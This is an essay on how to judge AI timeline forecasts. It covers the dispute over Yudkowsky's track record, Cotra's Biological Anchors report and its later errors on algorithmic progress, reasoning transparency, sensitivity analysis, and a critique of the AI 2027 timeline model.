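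Amodei's forecast of when AI will surpass almost all humans hasn't failed yet. In the 17 months between his statements of January 2025 and June 2026, the middle of his range moved roughly 11 months later, from about the start of 2027 to about the end of that year. If it keeps slipping at that rate, the AI he describes will arrive around the autumn of 2030, only just within his outer limit of "almost certainly no later than 2030".

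A student could use this record to adjust a leader's short-range forecasts, for example by tripling the stated wait to get a cautious upper estimate. The record is less useful for forecasts about dates ten years away, because Todd's comparison covers only 18 months.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky has made public predictions about technology since the 1990s. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (June 2022), the researcher Ben Garfinkel used them to argue that nobody should defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk more than to any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel accepted that the risk is serious and that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments.

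Two of Garfinkel's examples have clear outcomes. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he thought his own small team could build an AI that surpassed humans, probably by around 2008 or 2010.

A third example comes from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a small group with little computing power to find a few deep insights and create an AI that would rapidly improve itself. AI has instead advanced through huge amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also thought the reasons Yudkowsky gave were far too weak for such an extreme prediction. One was that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte. (Hanson had a failure of his own, having praised a project called CYC that now looks like a dead end.)

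Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a full review would give a better impression of Yudkowsky. Critics replied that such a list proves little, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose someone makes 20 bold predictions, each with 90% confidence. A well-calibrated forecaster would get at least two wrong 61% of the time. A forecaster so overconfident that only 60% of their predictions come true would almost always get at least two wrong. Knowing only that at least two predictions failed therefore favours overconfidence over good calibration by about 1.6 to 1. A complete count showing eight failures in 20 would favour it by about 500 to 1.

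One commenter pointed out that both clear failures came from the same early part of Yudkowsky's career. Garfinkel answered that old predictions are the ones whose outcomes people can judge. He also rejected a comparison of the early predictions to a silly school essay, because Yudkowsky had founded an organisation and devoted years of work to these beliefs.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected more broadly that anyone who develops new ideas in an unfamiliar field will get some things badly wrong, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Counting failures rewards people who say little or repeat the consensus. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for that and then give the corrected view substantial weight.

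Ngo gave an example in which Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and Ngo is 10% sure. A reader could halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, then give it 30% of the weight and give the other 70% to people who share Ngo's view. The result is 20.5%, about twice Ngo's figure. Ngo thought that a factor of two would seldom change a funding decision in such an uncertain field. He thought deference was mainly useful for showing people which ideas to take seriously.

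Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, replied that this suits researchers better than people who have to make decisions now. If AI were 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a different catastrophe would save humanity in only one future in 10,000, whereas it could do so in one in two if the risk were 50%. The value of that work would differ by a factor of 5,000, depending on whose probability a funder used.

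The same distinction applies to timelines. A student choosing a research topic can learn a lot from a pioneer whose probabilities are unreliable, but a civil servant choosing a date needs to know how far to adjust the pioneer's probability towards their own starting estimate. A list of selected failures can't show how large that adjustment should be, so Ngo's method requires the same complete record that Garfinkel would have needed to prove his case.

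Garfinkel later agreed with some of the criticism of *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*. He wrote that it was fair to call his central claim "importantly under-supported", because he had not weighed Yudkowsky's failures against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights. In hindsight, he would have either dropped the claim or defended it properly. He also regretted not explaining how he chose his examples. He had formed his impression while reading old papers and mailing lists, and used the cases that came to mind first.

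He still believed that Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions, and that people should publicly discuss the records of influential thinkers. He added that being early isn't proof of good judgement, since someone can reach a conclusion before everyone else by requiring less evidence. A pioneer may also become attached to a theory.

### From short-range accuracy to AGI

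A good record of predicting benchmark scores a year ahead helps a reader judge AGI forecasts only if people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late predict different scores. Suppose Kokotajlo thinks AI has a 60% chance of reaching a certain score and Erdil thinks it has a 50% chance. If AI reaches that score, the odds in favour of Kokotajlo's view over Erdil's rise by a factor of only 1.2.

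People with very different timelines often agree about the near future. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that the participants in the 2022 tournament who were most and least worried about AI gave similar answers on 45 shorter-range questions. The institute later compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-range risk and found correlations close to zero.

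In an example from Epoch AI, Eli Lifland has much shorter timelines than Ege Erdil, and a crucial disagreement between them is over how much can be inferred from benchmark progress about how close AGI is. Erdil could correctly predict every benchmark score for the next three years and still expect full automation to take much longer. For example, RE-Bench tasks give quick, clear feedback, while real AI research involves huge codebases and many tasks at once. A system can therefore beat human experts on the benchmark without being able to run a research project.

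Questions about AI's practical usefulness should separate the two sides better. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. Revenue grew faster than even the AI Digest respondents expected, which is evidence against his claim about usefulness. But a product can earn a lot of money without being close to replacing its users. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd reports that there hasn't been one. This doesn't favour either side, because both predicted it.

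Nobody knows how well skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range questions. A review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, cited in the forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?*, found no good data on this. But superforecasters have repeatedly expected too little AI progress, so a civil servant who relies on their 2047 median for AGI should probably move it earlier. How much earlier is a guess, because errors about benchmark scores over a few years don't show how far off a group's date for AGI is.

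The tournament's next important AI question, which resolves in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups strongly expected that outcome.

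## The Biological Anchors report and its critics

In the early 2020s, many people took their AI timelines from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. It came with a long report, spreadsheets and code. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that her method could not work and that AGI would probably come sooner, but he offered no comparable model. Their dispute is the closest thing there is to a test of detailed analysis against confident judgement.

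### How Cotra reached 2050

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when someone could afford the computation needed to train a transformative model. She defined this as software that could raise world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. The draft is more than 200 pages long, including appendices, according to Epoch AI.

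Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model with the algorithms of 2020. She then estimated how fast the amount of computation a project could afford would grow, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount required. The forecast date is when a project could afford the required amount.

Nobody knew the required amount, so Cotra used comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. She counted computation in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them. Her main hypotheses assume a neural network somewhat larger than a human brain:

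training computation = operations per second × seconds per training example × number of examples

Cotra put the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second and assumed that the model would need ten times as many. The number of training examples needed rises almost in proportion to the size of the network, and Yudkowsky rounds her estimate of that number to 10¹³. If each example lasts 100 seconds, training takes 10¹⁶ × 100 × 10¹³ = 10³¹ operations. If the model has to act for a year before it learns whether it did well, training takes about 300,000 times as many. Cotra called the length of an example her biggest source of uncertainty, and split the hypothesis into three versions.

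| Anchor | Assumption | Median operations needed in 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes while growing up, raised about 1,000-fold | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples lasting seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples lasting hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
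| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples lasting months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains computed over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | Not estimated | 10% |

The evolution anchor assumes about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm (10⁴ operations per second), for 10¹⁶ seconds. In the last row, Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century. She also gave almost no probability to amounts of computation that companies had already used, because if those were enough, some company would probably have built the model.

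The three anchors that require the least computation have 35% of the weight, and the lower half of the medium-horizon anchor adds 15%. The median of the combined distribution is therefore near 3 × 10³⁴ operations, about 300 billion times what GPT-3 took. Cotra expected cheaper chips and higher spending to make up much of the difference. She also expected better algorithms to halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, until the total gain reached a limit between 100-fold and 100,000-fold.

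In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) summarized the report's results as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. These were close to her all-things-considered view in 2020, so people who deferred to the report were also deferring to her.

### Yudkowsky's case against the method

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue in which he argues with invented versions of earlier forecasters and of Open Philanthropy. He begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that computers would match the brain's computing power by about 2010 and that strong AI would follow. Computers reached Moravec's estimate of that power in 2008, but strong AI didn't arrive.

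Yudkowsky argues that when advanced AI arrives depends on three things: how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the computing power people have. In Yudkowsky's view, Cotra swapped one biological comparison for another and still knew almost nothing about how much computing power people would need at each level of knowledge.

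He supports this with a comparison to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. They also use computation differently. He argues that averaging several such estimates and adding wide error bars doesn't help if none of them is connected to the answer.

Yudkowsky's most concrete criticism concerned algorithms. If algorithmic progress halved the required computation only every two to three years, algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone using 2006 methods should then have been able to match any 2021 AI system by using 50 times as much computing power. Yudkowsky thought this was plainly false, because researchers in 2006 could barely train networks more than a few layers deep.

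He was much less specific about his own forecast. He said that naming particular years was harmful, and he feared that any probabilities he wrote down would be worse than his intuitions. He conceded that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050". He advised people without special knowledge to plan on at most two years' warning.

Yudkowsky also defended relying on judgement that he couldn't fully explain. He thinks people who have watched many predictions fail develop a sense of which doubts matter. He can refute a particular doubt in writing, but he doesn't know how to teach readers to sense which doubts are worth refuting. Readers who lack this sense can't directly check whether Yudkowsky has it. He suggested that anyone who can predict when AGI will arrive should also be able to make bold predictions about the nearer future, which would give readers an indirect check.

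He himself predicted that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would be not much better than he expected GPT-4 to be. AI systems have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but companies changed their training methods as well as using more computation, so his prediction is hard to score.

Elsewhere in the dialogue, Yudkowsky argues that being unsure of a forecast is not by itself a reason to choose a later date. He is responding to people who wanted him to move towards 2050 out of humility. A character argues that anyone unsure of their own forecast should adopt a broader one, and that Cotra's was broader. Yudkowsky replies that a forecast with a median 50,000 years away is broader still, yet it implies about 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next 1,000 years.

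### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered that Yudkowsky had misread the report's purpose. Cotra estimated when companies could afford to build transformative AI by scaling up the methods of 2020, but she didn't assume they would build it that way. Somebody might already have found a cheaper method by then, so Karnofsky treated the result as a soft upper limit on the date. Cotra used it as a rough central estimate, because she thought other obstacles might cause delays that offset the time saved by cheaper methods.

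Karnofsky also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 for human-level AI. Most people at the time thought it was too remote to consider, and Karnofsky argued that if it arrives in the 2030s or 2040s, Moravec will have been closer than they were. Yudkowsky had mocked the report for putting AGI 30 years away, as forecasters have done for decades. Karnofsky replied that people who used the report reached different conclusions. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people with medians of 15 years or less.

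In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, his summary for general readers, Karnofsky called the Biological Anchors report the forecast he found most informative, but said its many assumptions and uncertain estimates made it less reliable. He added that the report did not give people who expected short timelines on other grounds a reason to change their minds.

Karnofsky's case against shorter timelines was mostly that he hadn't seen strong arguments for them and that such a dramatic claim carries a burden of proof. He treated the lack of a good published argument for an early date as a reason to expect a later one.

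### What went wrong with the forecast

The writer Scott Alexander reviewed the report in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He thinks Cotra was right about most of what her critics disputed. AI did improve mainly through more computation, and she came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly chips would get cheaper. But he considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible.

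That verdict assumes AGI will come fairly soon. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still gave a median of 2050 a few months later, though for a demanding milestone. The errors he found in the report's inputs don't depend on when AGI arrives.

Most of Alexander's figures come from John Crox, who in 2025 compared earlier forecasts with Epoch AI's data. "Effective compute" in the table is computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Alexander gives 3.6 both as the forecast growth of effective compute and as the later estimate for computation alone, so the forecast for computation alone is inferred by dividing 3.6 by 1.3.

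| Growth per year | Forecast | Later estimate | Gap after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold | 4,300-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | 54,000-fold |

Effective compute that grows 3.6-fold a year increases about 370,000-fold in ten years, while at 10.7-fold a year it increases about 20 billion-fold. Algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

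These growth rates affect the date much more than the anchors do. If the requirement is 3 × 10³⁴ operations and growth starts from GPT-3 in 2020, constant growth of 10.7-fold a year reaches it in about 11 years, and 3.6-fold a year in about 21. Cotra's date was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow. An anchor that is too high by a factor of 1,000 would delay the date by only about three years at the faster rate. Alexander found that the date barely changes when every anchor except the medium-horizon one is removed, including the one with the nematodes that critics had mocked.

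Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's study of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019, researchers could match its performance with about 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because many researchers work directly on improving scores on simple benchmarks, but nobody could yet work directly on improving a transformative model.

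Her adjustment made the error worse, but it wasn't the main cause. Even without it, halving every 16 months is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, far below threefold. Alexander says AlexNet's task had become easy, which left less to improve, while the most advanced AI systems had much more room for better algorithms. He says later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the difficulty of the task.

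The newer estimate is also uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates the gains from particular inventions. Mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each piece of text, improves efficiency by a factor of two or three. Five other changes together contribute a factor of less than 1.5, and tricks that researchers hadn't counted contribute perhaps another factor of two. The combined gain is at most ninefold, which a threefold annual rate would produce in two years. Other improvements, such as those that let models handle long documents, are additional. But even if algorithms improved only twofold a year, effective compute would grow 7.2-fold a year and exceed the forecast about 1,000-fold after ten years.

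### Correcting the inputs

Several people put different numbers into Cotra's model or built on it. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls changing the inputs he disagreed with in her spreadsheet when it came out and getting a median of about 2030. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research made a version in which the computation would become available around 2036. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040. The researcher Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which according to Alexander brought the date to 2043.

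Crox then made two changes to Davidson's model and got 2030, though Alexander presents this as the result of using Epoch AI's numbers. Faster growth rates moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox's estimate that 2024 AI systems could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which he admitted was hard to support with data. This estimate cut the computation required for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². Crox also warned that computation could grow at its current pace only until about 2030, because the next steps would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

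Yudkowsky regards the range of results as a sign that the method has no content. If the same approach gives 2030 or 2050 depending on the inputs, he asked Kokotajlo, why not admit that the intuition comes first? Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, using the model had changed his intuitions. But he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said his own intuitions still play a central role.

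Because the model was published, critics could identify which assumptions they disputed. A blogger called Nostalgebraist argued that the whole forecast depended on one or two numbers. He worried most about whether computing power would keep growing, which turned out not to be the problem. But he also quoted Cotra's admission about algorithms and complained that her forecast for them relied on a single paper. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected. He also thought her distribution was too narrow because she used fixed values for uncertain trends.

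### The price of a chalk mark

After Alexander's review appeared, Yudkowsky compared the dispute to an old story about a retired engineer. The engineer studies a broken machine for an hour, makes a chalk mark where the fault is, and sends the company a $500 bill, itemised as $5 for making the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it.

Cotra's report is 169 pages long by Yudkowsky's count. He argues that any bureaucracy can order a report of that length for $5, but that a correct conclusion is worth $495 and depends on informal knowledge that is hard to write down. He thinks the report impressed readers more than his dialogue did because it had graphs and equations, and that they should have cared only about whether each step was valid and the conclusion accurate.

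The company in the story can see the machine working before it pays the engineer, but in 2021 readers of Yudkowsky's dialogue had no similar way to check his claims.

It is also unclear how much of Yudkowsky's reasoning was right. He expected a new approach to AI to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, but Alexander thinks this hasn't happened, because progress has mostly followed predictable trends. One critic of the retrospective disagrees, citing models since 2024 that use much more computation to reason before they answer. Alexander considers that change too small to be what Yudkowsky meant. He still gives Yudkowsky credit for arguing that AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning would work quickly or because people would get tired of waiting and invent something better.

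Others suspect that social pressure partly influenced Cotra's date. One commenter on the retrospective suggested that if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have changed other inputs to keep a conclusion that sounded reasonable. The commenter had in mind the motivated thinking that affects most people, not dishonesty. As evidence, they cited her 2022 update, which moved in the same direction as opinion around her and was, by her account, due more to further thought and conversation than to events.

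Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him doubt this explanation. He said the AlexNet study was the only suitable one Cotra had, and her forecast would have been far too late even if she had adjusted its figure up instead of down. The commenter answered that her 2022 update contained about five changes that shortened her timelines, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress, so she could have reached an earlier date in 2020 in other ways.

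Alexander's answer works well for the input that failed most badly, because anyone can check that input against its source. It works less well for the weights on the anchors, which Cotra said depended on intuitions that differ from person to person. Outsiders can't rule out that social pressure influenced those weights, and it is even harder for them to rule out the opposite pressure on someone who publishes no inputs.

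### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's past timelines

In December 2025 Yudkowsky publicly asked how influential the report had been. He said Open Philanthropy staff had told him in person that it represented the views behind their funding decisions. He asked for evidence that anyone there with a median AI timeline under 30 years and a higher estimate of the danger had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

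People who knew the organisation described it differently. One wrote that many staff had median timelines under 30 years, and that, as far as they could tell, most of the AI safety funding went to work aimed at scenarios with early arrival and high risk, because staff thought they could do more good there. An engineer on Davidson's model, which gave earlier dates than Cotra's, said its basic version existed by December 2021, although Davidson didn't publish it until 2023. Yudkowsky was not satisfied by evidence that staff could voice other views, because he was asking who controlled the money.

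Another participant remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this private, because they feared that saying it publicly would draw others into AI without persuading them of the danger. If the recollection is accurate, an outsider who read the 2020 report as the view of everyone in that circle would have been misled.

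Yudkowsky also suggested that Open Philanthropy's caution had influenced outside forecasters, who then underestimated AI. A reply compared forecasts of how much the largest training runs would cost. In 2020 Cotra predicted $1 billion runs in 2025. In 2022 superforecasters, who had excellent general records, predicted a maximum of $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, had cost about $400 million to train. Cotra's detailed analysis put the figure about two and a half times too high, but it did far better on this question than the superforecasters, who expected the largest runs in 2030 to cost less than companies were already spending.

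### A log-score comparison

One participant in the December dispute doubted that Cotra's forecast had proved less accurate than Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky's might turn out to be too early. Comparing medians can't show which forecast was better, because Cotra gave a whole probability distribution. According to Alexander's earlier article, *Biological Anchors*, she gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

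The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. People still dispute whether AGI has arrived or when it will, so each row of the table assumes a date. Yudkowsky published no distribution, so the "early forecaster" is invented, starting from the even-odds bet he made in 2017, not wholly seriously, that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. The last column spreads 80% probability evenly over the years from 2021 to 2100, as someone with no idea when AGI would arrive might do.

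| Assumed arrival | Cotra | Early forecaster (invented) | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 or earlier | 10% (−2.30) | 50% (−0.69) | 11% (−2.21) |
| 2032–2052 | 40% (−0.92) | 35% (−1.05) | 21% (−1.56) |
| 2053–2100 | 30% (−1.20) | 10% (−2.30) | 48% (−0.73) |
| After 2100 or never | 20% (−1.61) | 5% (−3.00) | 20% (−1.61) |

If AGI arrives by 2031, the early forecaster outscores Cotra by 1.61, having given that outcome five times as much probability as she did. A confident sceptic who gave it 1% would score worse than Cotra, who gave it ten times as much. If AGI arrives between 2032 and 2052, Cotra does slightly better than the early forecaster, even if it comes in 2035, well before her median. Her defenders are therefore right that a forecast need not be terrible because its median is off by 15 or 20 years.

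The even spread is a harder test for the report. If AGI arrives by 2031, someone who spread the probability evenly would have done about as well as Cotra without any of her analysis. The score in this row gives some support to Yudkowsky's claim, made in the December dispute, that forecasters do better by saying "I don't know" than by saying many wrong things. In the next row, Cotra's analysis beats the even spread by a factor of almost two.

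### How much one case can show

Tournament results suggest that the better-argued of two forecasts is more accurate about 56% of the time. The worse-argued forecast is then more accurate 44% of the time, compared with 50% if argument makes no difference. Suppose a student thinks it equally likely that good argument helps this much or makes no difference, and counts the dispute over the Biological Anchors report as a clear win for Yudkowsky. The student's probability that good argument helps should fall only from 50% to 47%.

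Yudkowsky's dialogue may be weak evidence for trusting confident intuitions about AGI, because it is famous partly because events seem to have supported him. Many people had strong intuitions about AGI in 2021, with dates from a few years away to never, so some of them were bound to look right by 2026. Yudkowsky's own earlier confident dates for nanotechnology and AI had failed. A fair test would include the intuitions of everyone who was equally confident at the time.

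The case gives clearer evidence against Karnofsky's inference from missing arguments. In 2021 few people had published a detailed argument for AGI by 2030, but nobody had shown that algorithms would improve slowly. Cotra's model assumed a rate of improvement, which she took from one study and lowered. When an early forecast has no good published argument behind it, readers have less reason to move towards it, but no extra reason to move towards a late one.

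## Methods for judging the reasoning behind a forecast

Critics could find the weakest input in Cotra's report because she had told readers how little research supported it. Most forecasts don't come with such a warning, but readers can ask for one. They can also test a published model to see which assumptions determine its predicted date.

### Reasoning transparency

In 2017 Muehlhauser, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, published a guide to "reasoning transparency". He wanted analysts to help readers answer the question "How should I update my view in response to this?" He advised them to open with a summary that links to the details, say which considerations matter most to the conclusion, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it.

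Support can take forms other than a citation. Muehlhauser's list includes careful reading of studies the writer is qualified to assess, quick skimming of studies the writer can barely assess, expert opinion, simple arguments that seem questionable, and general intuitions about how the world works. Any of these is acceptable if the writer labels it. In a report on consciousness, Muehlhauser gave the probability that each of various animals is conscious and included a table comparing the animals on four factors. He told readers that he had chosen the probabilities by intuition and filled in the table afterwards. Without that note, they might have thought he had calculated the probabilities from the table.

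Analysts can follow the guide without writing at great length. One of its examples, a GiveWell charity review, has 125 endnotes, but Muehlhauser thinks most analysts shouldn't go that far. They can also follow it while keeping some information confidential. He quotes a colleague who admitted that his view came from many undocumented conversations, and then separated the parts of his argument that should be uncontroversial from the parts that relied on information he couldn't share.

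### A thin forecast and a detailed one

In June 2026, Amodei forecast that "powerful AI" is likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two. He named the consideration that matters most, which many one-line forecasts omit. But "likely" could mean 60% or 90%, and he gave no probability that scaling laws will hold. Suppose he is 90% sure of powerful AI if they hold and expects none otherwise. His overall probability is then 81% if he is 90% sure they will hold, but only 45% if he is 50% sure. He also didn't say whether he relies on the public trend or on unreleased results. He could clarify all of this in two sentences without revealing any secrets.

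The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released on 31 December 2025, does much better. The group says that only some of the model's inputs come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder, but he moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo listed evidence that would change his mind. For example, he would expect AGI sooner if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it only doubled.

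Kokotajlo also disclosed that private information pushed him towards somewhat earlier dates and that he planned to revisit his forecast within about three months. In April he moved his median for an Automated Coder earlier by more than a year. Outsiders knew in advance which way he expected to move, but they still can't tell how much the private information contributed, because the reasons he published in April were mostly public test results.

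A short forecast can also meet Muehlhauser's standard. In January 2026 Cotra predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete, with a 50% success rate, by the end of the year. The best AI could then manage tasks of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Recent growth looked faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a wide 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. Readers could see that her mistake was probably to allow too little for the possible speed-up she had noticed.

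### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis changes one input of a model at a time and records how far the result moves. Suppose that in January 2027 AI can complete software tasks that take a person eight hours. An invented forecaster believes that AI will replace programmers when it can complete tasks of 2,048 hours, or about one working year. Task length then has to double eight times. The model has three inputs: the task length required, the time T that the next doubling takes, and the ratio r between the time each doubling takes and the time the previous one took. For n doublings, the wait is:

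wait = T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and the wait is n × T. The forecaster's central values of eight doublings, six months per doubling and a ratio of 1 give a wait of 48 months, and so a date of January 2031.

| Input | Central value | Range tested | Resulting dates | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length required | 2,048 hours | 512 to 8,192 hours | January 2030 to January 2032 | 2 years |
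| Time for the next doubling | 6 months | 4 to 8 months | September 2029 to May 2032 | 2.7 years |
| Ratio between successive doublings | 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | February 2029 to April 2035 | 6.2 years |

If the forecaster's estimate of the required task length is four times too high or too low, the forecast date is off by only a year. The ratio between successive doubling times matters far more because its effect compounds. At a ratio of 0.8, the eighth doubling takes less than six weeks, while at 1.2 it takes more than 21 months. This ratio is also the hardest of the three inputs to estimate, because the forecaster has to know how the rate of progress is changing.

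Changing one input at a time can hide how the inputs work together. If the forecaster had started with a ratio of 0.8, the same range of required task lengths would have moved the date by less than five months. Someone who saw only that test might conclude that the date was robust, even though the forecaster had assumed that progress would speed up dramatically. The range tested for each input is also a judgement, and a forecaster can make a model look stable by choosing narrow ranges.

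Real models can have the same weakness. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes an alternative to the AI Futures Model that uses eight inputs instead of 33. Thomas Kwa, who built it, noted that changing one input to the larger model, the equivalent of the ratio above, could move the date of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His model leaves that input out. In his sensitivity analysis, the two inputs that delayed automation most were how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much better AI must get to automate more of the work. Both had to be unfavourable to push the date past 2036. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and put little weight on the exact year because he hadn't thought much about the exact values of the inputs.

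### An audit of AI 2027's timeline model

AI 2027 came with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that a leading company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. The AI Futures Project published *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* about six months later.

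titotal's main target was an assumed curve. The model gave 45% weight to a case in which each doubling of task length took 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the waits add up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, however many doublings there are. The curve therefore reaches an infinite task length in less than four years, even before the model adds any speed-up from AI doing AI research.

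What AI could do at the start hardly mattered in that case, because the 45 months depend only on the first doubling time and the 10%. When a Reddit user changed the starting task length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the full model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The AI Futures Project replied that nobody should change the starting length alone. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI limited to 15-nanosecond tasks would be at a much earlier point on the curve, where doublings take far longer. Under that rule, starting at 15 nanoseconds would delay the infinite point by about 160 years. The reply is a good one, but it means the forecast depended on the assumption that doublings get steadily easier, which the past data couldn't establish. titotal fitted two curves to the same 11 data points about equally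 well. By 2030, task length reached infinity on one curve and a few months on the other.

The group's case for the curve is mainly theoretical. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has no upper limit on task length, so if such an AI exists, the trend must at some point have risen faster than any steady doubling. The group also argues that very long tasks draw on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at some of them should improve at the rest. It conceded that its thinking was "underdeveloped" when it published the model, but concluded that it should have given the curve more than 45%.

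These arguments support some acceleration but don't show how much. Lifland tried to estimate the ratio from his experience of coding, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. He got about 0.93 when he compared tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks, and about 0.7 when he compared tasks that take weeks with tasks that take years. In the invented model above, those two ratios give dates 19 months apart.

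### The errors the group accepted

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that a few years earlier AI had been making AI research slower than it would have been with no AI at all, which contradicted the forecasters' own estimates. The cause was a bug. The model assumed that AI was already making research 1.1 times as fast and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Halfway between these points, the code used their geometric mean, 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. Fixing this bug alone moved the median date nine months later.

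Another problem was a graph that the group published on its website and shared on social media. The caption described doublings that each got 15% easier, while the model used 10%, and no run of the model had produced the curve. The group apologised and explained that Lifland had planned to replace it with a real run, but time ran out. Months after the critique, the group found a bug in the graph's code, so the curve didn't match its caption either. It argued that the mistake had made its case look weaker, because AI's actual results in 2025 would have looked more impressive next to the model's slower central run. That may be true, but people who compared new results with the graph wrongly thought they were testing the model.

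titotal also had to withdraw a claim that the group had left one input out of its write-up, because the input was there. It was fair to complain that the write-up described fitting a curve to RE-Bench benchmark scores, when the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement. The group agreed that it hadn't made this fully clear.

The group paid $500 each to two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson. Their corrections, along with a few smaller changes by the group, moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 in the simpler version of the model, using Lifland's inputs. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

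### What readers could and couldn't see

Nobody could have found these errors if the group had published only the year 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that people get criticism this thorough by posting a wrong answer at length. A forecaster who keeps a model private may have similar bugs and never learn of them.

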